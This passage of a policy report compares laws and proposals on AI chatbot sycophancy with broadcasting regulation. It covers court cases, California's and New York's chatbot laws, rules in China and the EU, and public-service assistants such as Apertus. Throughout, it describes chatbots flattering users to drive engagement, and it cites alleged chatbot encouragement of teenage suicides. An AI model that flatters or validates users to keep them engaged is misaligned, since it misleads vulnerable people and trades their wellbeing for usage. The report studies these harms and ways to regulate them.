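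The one well-known early ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, saying she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. She allowed product-defect claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

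Character.AI and Google, which the mother had also sued, settled this and several similar cases in January 2026, according to *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026). As a result, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Legal scholars disagree about what courts should do next. Staff of the California committee adopt the view of Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, that the government may stop an AI that is operating on its own. Eugene Volokh and colleagues, whom the staff also cite, agree that an AI program has no self to express, but they are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects its output, largely because people have a right to seek it out and hear it. A ban on flattery would restrict what a willing adult may hear.

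If courts do treat chatbot output as speech, a law's survival will depend largely on whether it is *content based* or *content neutral*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) explains that a law is content based if officials have to examine a message to decide whether someone has broken it. Such a law survives only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means, while a content-neutral law faces an easier test. Officials can enforce a two-hour limit on a child's daily use without reading any messages, but to enforce a ban on flattery, they would have to read the assistant's answers and decide, for example, whether a child's poem deserved the praise. The time limit is therefore easier to defend in court, although it does nothing about what the assistant says during those two hours.

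Rules on testing and reporting may also violate the First Amendment. Sofi cites a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court that covers California found that parts of the state's law on online services for children probably did. The law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to limit that exposure. In 2025, however, the same court mostly refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before a platform shows a child a feed based on the child's past behaviour. Rules on how a product holds attention may therefore be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than rules on what it says.

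### Europe's broader basis for media duties

European law relies less on the scarcity of frequencies to justify regulating broadcasters. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but explicitly allows states to license broadcasters. Courts have accepted special duties for television because it can strongly influence public opinion and because democracies need a range of views.

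Germany's constitutional court held in 1981 that legislators must protect diversity in broadcasting even if the shortage of frequencies ends. In a 2018 ruling on the broadcasting levy, it argued that the internet had made this more important. It noted that online services may show people more of what they already think, and that some aim to keep users on the page to make their advertising more valuable. That argument comes close to a legal reason for regulating an assistant optimized for engagement.

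The European Union already applies some media duties to services that use no broadcasting frequencies. At least 30% of the European catalogues of Netflix and similar services must be European works. A European legislature could probably require a large assistant to refer users to a range of news sources, for example, but a similar American law would face an immediate challenge under *Moody*. Broader power to regulate media is also easier to misuse, as Poland's government showed when it took over public television. Even a lawful duty may be impractical, since an assistant has no schedule in which a regulator could count hours of news.

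### California dropped its engagement ban

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, began as an attempt to restrict engagement directly. The version a Senate committee considered in April 2025 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". These limits would have applied to users of every age, and outside auditors would have checked that companies complied.

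The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the engagement clause restricted speech and would not survive in court. It said there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to justify limiting what adults could use. The clause was also hard to interpret. For example, an assistant that offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list encourages another message, but most users would call the offer helpful.

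The enacted law omits the engagement clause and the audits. According to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content that promotes suicide and for referring users at risk to a crisis line. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be under 18 to take a break. From July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

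Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that state legislators generally preferred disclosure and safety procedures to audits. Disclosure is cheap and fairly easy to defend in court, but it is a weak remedy for sycophancy because someone can know that a chatbot is a machine and still enjoy its agreement.

### California's second law

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The name refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, this probably includes some general-purpose assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

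The final text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has four main parts for companies that let children use their chatbots:

- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- By default, the chatbot does not carry information from one conversation into the next, sends no push notifications, and limits a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
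- The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance, or giving praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context".
- An outside auditor must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that.

Some research supports the memory setting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that memory made most of the models they tested more sycophantic, though they did not study children.

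Legislators changed the flattery clause late in the process. In the June 2026 draft, an answer was *sycophantic* if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Companies would have had to prevent answers sycophantic enough to impair a child's ability to decide freely. To prove a violation, an investigator might have needed to examine the company's reward signals and A/B tests.

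The final wording is much easier to apply, because anyone who reads the conversation can judge whether the praise was excessive. But it covers fewer kinds of sycophancy. If a girl says her teacher is unfair and the chatbot agrees after hearing only her side, it has endorsed her story without praising her, so the clause may not apply.

The audit requirement also became weaker. The June draft required annual audits, with full reports going to the state's attorney general. Under the final law, the attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report only for cause, while the public gets a shorter summary. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though it may not tie the fee to the result. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably includes many makers of specialist companion apps.

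The three-hour break reminders in California's old law lapse on 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections don't start until 1 July, so the state will require neither for six months.

### New York banned flattery

In October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which lists 12 "unsafe" features that chatbots may not use with anyone under 18. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans a chatbot from claiming to be human, claiming a personal relationship with the user, expressing personal opinions, or using personal information the child gave it more than 12 hours earlier. It also bans "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word.

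Another clause bans outputs that optimize engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. No other part of either state's law explicitly treats engagement as the problem. Under this clause, a company can still train a chatbot for engagement as long as engagement doesn't override safety. And because the clause refers to the chatbot's own guardrails, it would barely restrict a company that had set very few.

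The original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), was stricter in almost every respect except flattery, which it banned only when it took priority over the user's safety. It also banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and let injured users sue both the chatbot's operator and the model's developer. A later draft, New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), removed the pronoun ban and the private lawsuits but extended the ban to all flattery. The final version no longer names developers as responsible parties.

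The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* presents the objections of New York's main business lobby to an earlier draft of the bill. The lobby argued that the bill would effectively ban children from useful tools, including tutoring software, and that students who cannot afford a private tutor would lose the most. It said an AI tutor could break the law by telling a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." It called the engagement clause vague and circular. It also wanted the state to wait, because New York's first law on AI companions had taken effect only in November 2025.

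Legislators addressed some of these objections by dropping the pronoun ban and the private lawsuits. They also exempted tools for research or technical assistance that cannot discuss anything else. But they left the wording of the engagement clause unchanged, and the definition of a covered chatbot still includes most general-purpose assistants.

Vagueness is the most serious objection, and businesses are not the only ones to raise it. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that the law does not clearly separate ordinary responsiveness from banned behaviour. A company unsure whether honest praise counts as flattery can lower its risk by never praising children. Stations made a similar choice when they avoided controversial subjects under the Fairness Doctrine. California's test is whether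 praise is disproportionate, which at least lets a chatbot tell a child that a good essay is good.

The penalty in New York is uncertain too, because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and it is unclear what counts as one. A company whose chatbot gave 1,000 flattering answers could owe up to $25 million if each answer is a violation, but perhaps only $25,000 if the violation is offering a chatbot that flatters. California's law is clearer, allowing up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, about twice what Univision paid for its missing children's programmes.

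Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, calls New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. The law targets sycophancy most directly, but it is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than California's time limits because officials must judge the content of each answer.

### China's rules and the European Union's plans

In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued final rules for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The rules took effect in July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before launching such a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that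 these services may not give minors content that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotions.

The draft of December 2025 dealt more directly with engagement. It required that users of any age be reminded to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have needed separate consent before training their models on emotional conversations. Sofi argues that American regulators could borrow some of these ideas, because a timed reminder or a rule about data does not require officials to judge what a chatbot says. But the draft also required content to follow "socialist core values". When the same regulator oversees both safety and political content, a company cannot easily refuse a political request, because it needs the regulator's goodwill to launch its next product.

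The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, describe this duty as the main way the act dealt with companion chatbots, which it treated as low risk. The act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers adults as well as children and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It might apply to a chatbot that pressured a lonely user into spending their savings, but ordinary flattery would rarely meet the standard of significant harm.

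Stricter European rules are still being planned. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with parental consent for users aged 13 to 15. The European Commission consulted in 2025 on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and planned to propose it in late 2026. The Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some years.

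### Chatbot laws beside broadcasting rules

The table compares these laws with three broadcasting rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Proof of compliance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Doctrine | Broadcast licence | Cover controversial issues and contrasting views | Viewers' complaints | Order to air more, or in theory loss of licence |
| US children's television rules | Television licence | Three hours a week of educational programmes, limits on advertising | Labels and public reports | Delayed renewal, fines |
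| ITV's programme duties | Valuable regional licence | Quotas for news and other programmes | Regulator's checks on output | Fines or loss of licence |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot | Disclose AI, prevent suicide content | Published procedure, yearly report | Lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbot open to children | Assess risks, set protective defaults, limit flattery | Records, outside audits by 2029 | Up to $15,000 per child, lawsuits for actual harm |
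| New York S9051B | Most chatbots, unless the user is a verified adult | Avoid 12 features, including flattery | Age checks, no audit | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| China's 2026 rules | Emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Assess safety, protect minors | Filing with the regulator | Legal liability for providers |
| EU AI Act | AI that interacts with people | Disclose AI, avoid harmful manipulation | No routine audit of these duties | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

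American states have no valuable licence to offer chatbot companies, so they have mostly told the companies what to avoid. No law in the table requires an assistant to provide anything like a news bulletin.

A chatbot company can also avoid most of the duties by turning children away, which a television station could not do. Eichen and Leong explain that, under SB 1119, a company that excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Character.AI had already banned users under 18 in October 2025, after the lawsuits. If other companies follow, the bans will make children safer from bad chatbots but also keep them from using good ones.

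Some broadcasting rules transfer more easily than others. American stations must identify paid advertising, and SB 1119 requires labels on advertisements that children see. It also bans companies from using a profile of the child to target those advertisements. Age checks serve roughly the same purpose as late-night scheduling for broadcasts like Carlin's monologue, which is to keep material from children without banning it for everyone. They are more accurate than scheduling but more intrusive, because adults could listen to late-night radio without proving their age.

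### What protects adults, and what changes the training?

Adults get much less protection than children. SB 243's suicide procedures cover users of every age, and New York's 2025 law requires regular reminders to all users that they are talking to an AI. But neither state's chatbot laws limit how much an assistant may flatter verified adults. OpenAI could probably release the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to them today without breaking these laws, if it kept its suicide procedures.

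Child-protection rules may also give a more restrained assistant to adults who do not verify their age. New York's law treats users as possible children until the company has checked their age, and SB 1119 lets companies apply the child protections to everyone instead of checking. Some adults will like the result, even though no one asked whether they wanted it.

General consumer law may do more for adults. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Consumer law already applies to every kind of product and does not require a definition of sycophancy. But the states have to prove deception or harm after it has happened, and a lawsuit against one company gives others only a rough idea of what they must change.

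Fraser and colleagues want to go further and give companies a general duty of care towards their users. This would protect adults too, and cover harms that no legislator has foreseen. It would be about as vague as the "public interest" duty that American stations largely ignored, but it might work better, because a court can award damages in proportion to the harm, while the FCC's main threat was to close the station.

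No law in the table regulates what a company may put in its reward signal. California's SB 1119 comes closest. It forbids companies to use a child's personal information for anything beyond what is necessary to provide the service, keep it safe or comply with the law. This might keep children's thumbs-up clicks and conversations out of training, though a company could argue that training is part of maintaining the service. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, asked for an explicit ban on training with children's conversations, but the final law does not contain one.

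The most detailed demands about training have no legal force. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked the companies to train the people who rate answers to recognize sycophancy, and to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. They also asked them to tie managers' performance reviews to safety as well as growth, and to publish the changes they make to training when they find a problem. Although these requests aren't binding, companies know that the same officials can sue them.

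A law about reward signals might be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on flattery. It could require a company to tell an auditor how heavily it weights clicks and return visits, and no official would have to judge whether an answer was too flattering. It would also apply to systems that simply give users what they respond to, where *Moody* left the most room for regulation. Companies could still argue that the state was controlling how they train their assistants in order to change what the assistants say, and no court has settled the point.

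Such a law would also miss some sycophancy, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that badly written training criteria can encourage it even without user feedback. A company could report that user approval had no weight in its training and still release a sycophantic model, so an auditor would need to test the finished model too.

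## Should there be a public-service AI assistant?

So far, legislators have mostly tried to restrict what private companies' chatbots do. A government could also fund its own assistant, much as Britain set up the BBC, without limiting what other assistants may say. Several people have proposed this, and a few governments have begun parts of it. Many of these advocates and governments mainly want to depend less on American companies. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), for example, argues that Canada should not rely on American firms for essential services. But a home-grown assistant could still learn to flatter people if it were trained on thumbs-up clicks.

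### What people have proposed

*Policy 101*, a Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, uses *public AI* to mean systems that governments and non-profits develop for the public's benefit. The term covers very different jobs. A public body can build a model, run an assistant on a model that someone else built, or teach people about AI without doing either.

Brandon Jackson made the most ambitious British proposal in a collection of essays by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024), available from the London research institute Chatham House. He calls for a "British AI Corporation" modelled on the BBC, with a charter committing it to strengthening fairness, honesty and creativity. The government would provide about £250 million and preferential access to public computing. After that, the corporation would rely mainly on income from the use of its products. Jackson points out that the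 early BBC took a cut of every radio set sold, which gave it a reason to make programmes people wanted.

This funding plan could bring back part of the problem. The early BBC earned more when a household bought a radio, but not when it listened for another hour. A corporation that earns money each time someone uses its assistant has a reason to encourage more use, and flattery is one way to do that.

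Others would give the job to the BBC. In *Broadcasting*, a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Viscount Colville suggested that the BBC could train a language model with a private partner such as Anthropic, though he admitted this might be a fantasy. Liverpool Hope University's *Liverpool Hope academic calls on incoming BBC Director General* (2026) describes a cheaper idea from David Reid, a professor there. His "Reith 2.0" would run an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers under British control. It would include lessons about AI, in the tradition of the BBC's Computer Literacy Project of the 1980s.

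The British government is considering whether the BBC should teach people about AI, but not whether it should provide an AI assistant. The government's Green Paper on the BBC's next charter, *Britain’s Story* (2025), lists options that include a role for the BBC in teaching digital skills, including AI, and a duty to explain how it uses AI itself. *A blueprint for permanent decline* (Chivers, 2026) criticizes the government for not considering whether the BBC could build public social media or video platforms. The BBC has looked at building its own AI model, but only the BBC would have been able to use the model's output, according to Arab News' *Britain’s BBC considers building in-house AI model*.

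Lessons might help people recognize flattery, but they would not change how companies train their assistants.

### What Switzerland built

Switzerland has a publicly funded model called Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download the model and inspect its code and training data.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing for Apertus would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. They assume $6 to $10 per processor hour, with 6 million hours for the final training run and perhaps 10 million for the whole project. About 20 researchers also spent much of their time on it for six months. A journalist who mocked Apertus for its errors, quoted in SwissCommunity's *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking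 AI model*, put the cost much lower, at ten million Swiss francs. The gap may partly reflect different ways of valuing time on a supercomputer that Switzerland already owned.

The first version of Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the best commercial models scored above 92%. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can also interpret images. The Zurich agency Liip tested version 1.5 in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it gave more useful answers than before but was still worse than commercial models at keeping to what its sources supported. Liip had not yet used Apertus for any client.

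Apertus does better at translation. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, and the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. A Basel news site uses it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*.

People had downloaded Apertus four million times by September 2026, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy might serve a whole canton and another might never run. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using it.

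Apertus is also a model, not a service, so most people can use it only through an assistant that someone else runs. A non-profit website currently offers it free using donated computing, but the site's operators have said they will explore advertising and subscriptions. A publicly funded model could therefore reach people through a chatbot funded by advertisements.

User approval can also influence a public model. For controversial questions, the Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles and had another model score answers by how well they followed it. In a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97%, though it is easy to agree with a general principle such as personal autonomy. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that since September 2026, people who choose Apertus in Lumo, an assistant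 from the privacy company Proton, can send feedback to help the researchers improve the model. Feedback will help the researchers find mistakes, but if they reward the model for answers that users like, they will face the same pressure as OpenAI.

### South Korea's free assistant

South Korea is attempting a public service on a far larger scale. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Kim, 2026) describes a free chatbot with no usage limits, due in December 2026. The science ministry is in charge, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (2026). *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked companies to bid and required 50% domestic models. The programme runs through 2030 and includes an agent that helps people use public services.

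| Project | Model | Assistant for the public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Corporation | Its own systems | Yes | Proposed in 2024 |
| BBC language model | New, with a private partner | Yes | Suggested in January 2026 |
| Reith 2.0 | Existing open-weight model | Yes, with lessons about AI | Proposed in May 2026 |
| BBC charter options | None | No, lessons only | Under consideration |
| Apertus | Its own | Through other organisations | Available since 2025 |
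| South Korea's AI for All | 50% domestic | Yes, free and unlimited | Due in December 2026 |

### Why a public assistant might be worth having

A public assistant would not need to be as popular as a commercial one. People liked Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version least, so a company that depends on renewals or advertising would risk losing income by releasing it. A public body with secure funding could offer it to anyone who wanted it, and people could still use ChatGPT.

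A public assistant could also be a benchmark for private ones. A public body could publish its reward signals and test results, which companies rarely do. If its assistant kept 80% of its correct answers when users objected and a similar private one kept 60%, schools and journalists could ask the company why. This would work even if few people used the public assistant. Openness has already helped other developers. AI Singapore, a government programme, told Ibrahim that it built a version of its own model on Apertus because researchers can see exactly what went into Apertus.

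The third argument is access. A public assistant could be ad-free for everyone, including people who can't afford ChatGPT's more expensive plans. It could also serve people whom companies have little reason to serve, such as speakers of Romansh, a small Swiss language that Apertus covers.

### Cost and keeping up

Jackson's £250 million would pay for a model like Apertus and several years of salaries, but OpenAI takes in about that much in under three days. Ibrahim quotes an engineer at a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, who thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Closing such a gap takes new training runs every year, and Apertus already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing capacity.

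A public assistant doesn't need to match the best models at everything. For advice about a quarrel with a sister, tact and honesty matter more than skill at advanced mathematics. A public body could also save most of the training cost by using an open-weight model, as Reid suggests. AI Singapore adapted such models from Google and Alibaba after finding it hard to balance cost and usefulness. But an open-weight model comes with habits from its original training, possibly including sycophancy, and its maker may not disclose what that training rewarded. The public body would have to test for such habits and train some of them away.

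Running the assistant may be the larger expense. Suppose 10 million people each ask 20 questions a week. If an answer costs a fifth of a penny, the bill is about £21 million a year. If people instead give it longer tasks that cost 5p each, the bill rises to £520 million, more than an eighth of the BBC's licence fee income. The bill also grows as more people use the assistant. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, reports that these costs are still uncertain for South Korea's unlimited service.

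The BBC could hardly absorb such costs. Its licence fee income has fallen by more than 30% in a decade after inflation, according to the Green Paper. The BBC is also trying to save £700 million a year by March 2028. The National Audit Office warned that further savings could weaken the BBC's data and cybersecurity work and delay replacing ageing technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*).

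### Would people use it?

A public assistant would compete with products that people already know. In the survey for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 58% of respondents named ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25% named Gemini. Nearly 23 million people in South Korea used ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026). A free public assistant that gives worse answers may attract few of these users.

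But many people use more than one assistant. In the same survey, 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini. People might therefore use a public assistant for a second opinion, especially on personal or medical questions.

Children may be the best first audience for a public-service assistant, because companies such as Character.AI now turn them away. PBS reached many young children with *Sesame Street* even though the network had a small share of viewing. A public tutor that praises good work and corrects bad work could do the most good where companies have withdrawn. But it could drive out commercial products where companies still offer them, as educational publishers feared when the BBC launched its free learning service.

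### Private conversations and the state

The risk of government misuse is the most serious objection to a public-service assistant, because the people with the most power over it would also have the most to gain from misusing it. People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and failing marriages, and a government that ran the assistant might try to read those conversations. It might also try to change what people hear about an election. That would be harder to notice than the Polish governing party's takeover of state television, because everyone could see what the channel broadcast, while only the user sees an assistant's answer.

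Technical design can reduce the risk. Proton encrypts Lumo's chats so that the company cannot read the stored copies. If the model is public, outsiders can put the same questions to their own copy and to the official service, then look for suspicious differences. They would also need to see the official system prompt, because a government could slant the answers by adding a few sentences of instructions there, without changing the model.

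The Swiss researchers have deliberately kept politicians out of Apertus. Sanders and Schneier object that citizens therefore have less control over it than they might expect to have over a public water company. That is a loss, since the researchers wrote the model's principles themselves. But for a system that answers political questions in private, too little political control is probably safer than too much.

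### Can people simply pay for a better assistant?

If users dislike flattery, companies should supply less of it even without state intervention. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives this view some support. People in its experiment did not know which version of a chatbot they had. They rated a more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. These differences are tiny, but they suggest companies would gain little by adding more flattery.

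They don't show that the present amount of flattery is good for people. We would also expect this result if companies had already adjusted their models to the level users like best.

Paid subscriptions remove the advertisements, but the company still wants users to renew. They also don't help people who can't afford them. If affordability were the only problem, a government could subsidize subscriptions to private assistants, which would probably cost less than building a public one.

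### What the mandate would have to settle

A duty to "serve the public" would mean as little as the "public interest" standard in American broadcasting law, which the law never defined. The goal has to cover cases where pleasing users conflicts with helping them. For example, the assistant should keep a correct answer unless the user offers new evidence, and should mention the other person's side when a user describes a quarrel. Adults should still be able to ask for a gentler tone.

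The *measure* of success could combine published tests of these behaviours with surveys of volunteers, weeks later, about how the advice turned out. Managers also need to track use, because the assistant can only help people who use it. Counting the people who use it at least once a year is safer than counting messages, since prolonging conversations would raise only the message count. Neither figure should be part of the reward signal.

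Funding should be set for longer than one parliament and rise with the number of users, up to a limit. With a fixed grant, the service would have to ration answers just as it became popular. An independent commission could calculate the amount, as one does for Germany's public broadcasters.

Ministers should appoint only a minority of the board, and members' terms should end in different years. The board should publish every change to the system prompt, and no minister should be able to order one.

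*Privacy* rules should prevent the service from keeping conversations unless the user agrees, and require a court order before any official can read one. Privacy is harder to protect if the assistant also deals with government offices. The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) reports that South Korea will prioritize agents offering public services that foreign platforms lack. An agent that applies for a benefit needs the applicant's identity, so it should not share a memory with a chatbot the same person uses to talk about their worries.

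### Buying better assistants instead

Governments also buy assistants for civil servants, schools and hospitals, and can set conditions when they do. If a government bought subscriptions for 500,000 employees at £15 a month, the contract would be worth £90 million a year, which would give a company a strong reason to answer questions about its training. The government could require the company to disclose how heavily it weights user approval, pass a sycophancy test and keep employees' conversations out of training. The government would have to pay for audits, and might pay more for the subscriptions, but it wouldn't need to build its own assistant.

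South Korea's tender shows that a government can set conditions on the models inside a service, although its 50% rule covers the models' origin rather than their behavior. Such conditions can also become political, as when President Trump ordered American agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A sycophancy test is less likely to become political if it uses questions with agreed answers and leaves out political opinions.

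Jackson objects to relying on procurement because public money disappears into private contracts, citing a deal worth up to £330 million for a health data platform. Jackson argues that a British AI Corporation could compete for such work, and the public would own the result. A more immediate weakness of procurement is that a company can supply a frank version of its assistant to the government and keep selling a flattering one to everyone else. Contracts for office software would also not cover the personal conversations in which flattery probably does the most harm.

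Even so, procurement is the better place to start. A government can add conditions when it renews a contract, and learn from the results whether the tests work. It could then run a small public assistant for schools on an open-weight model, and decide after a few years whether enough children use it to justify anything larger.
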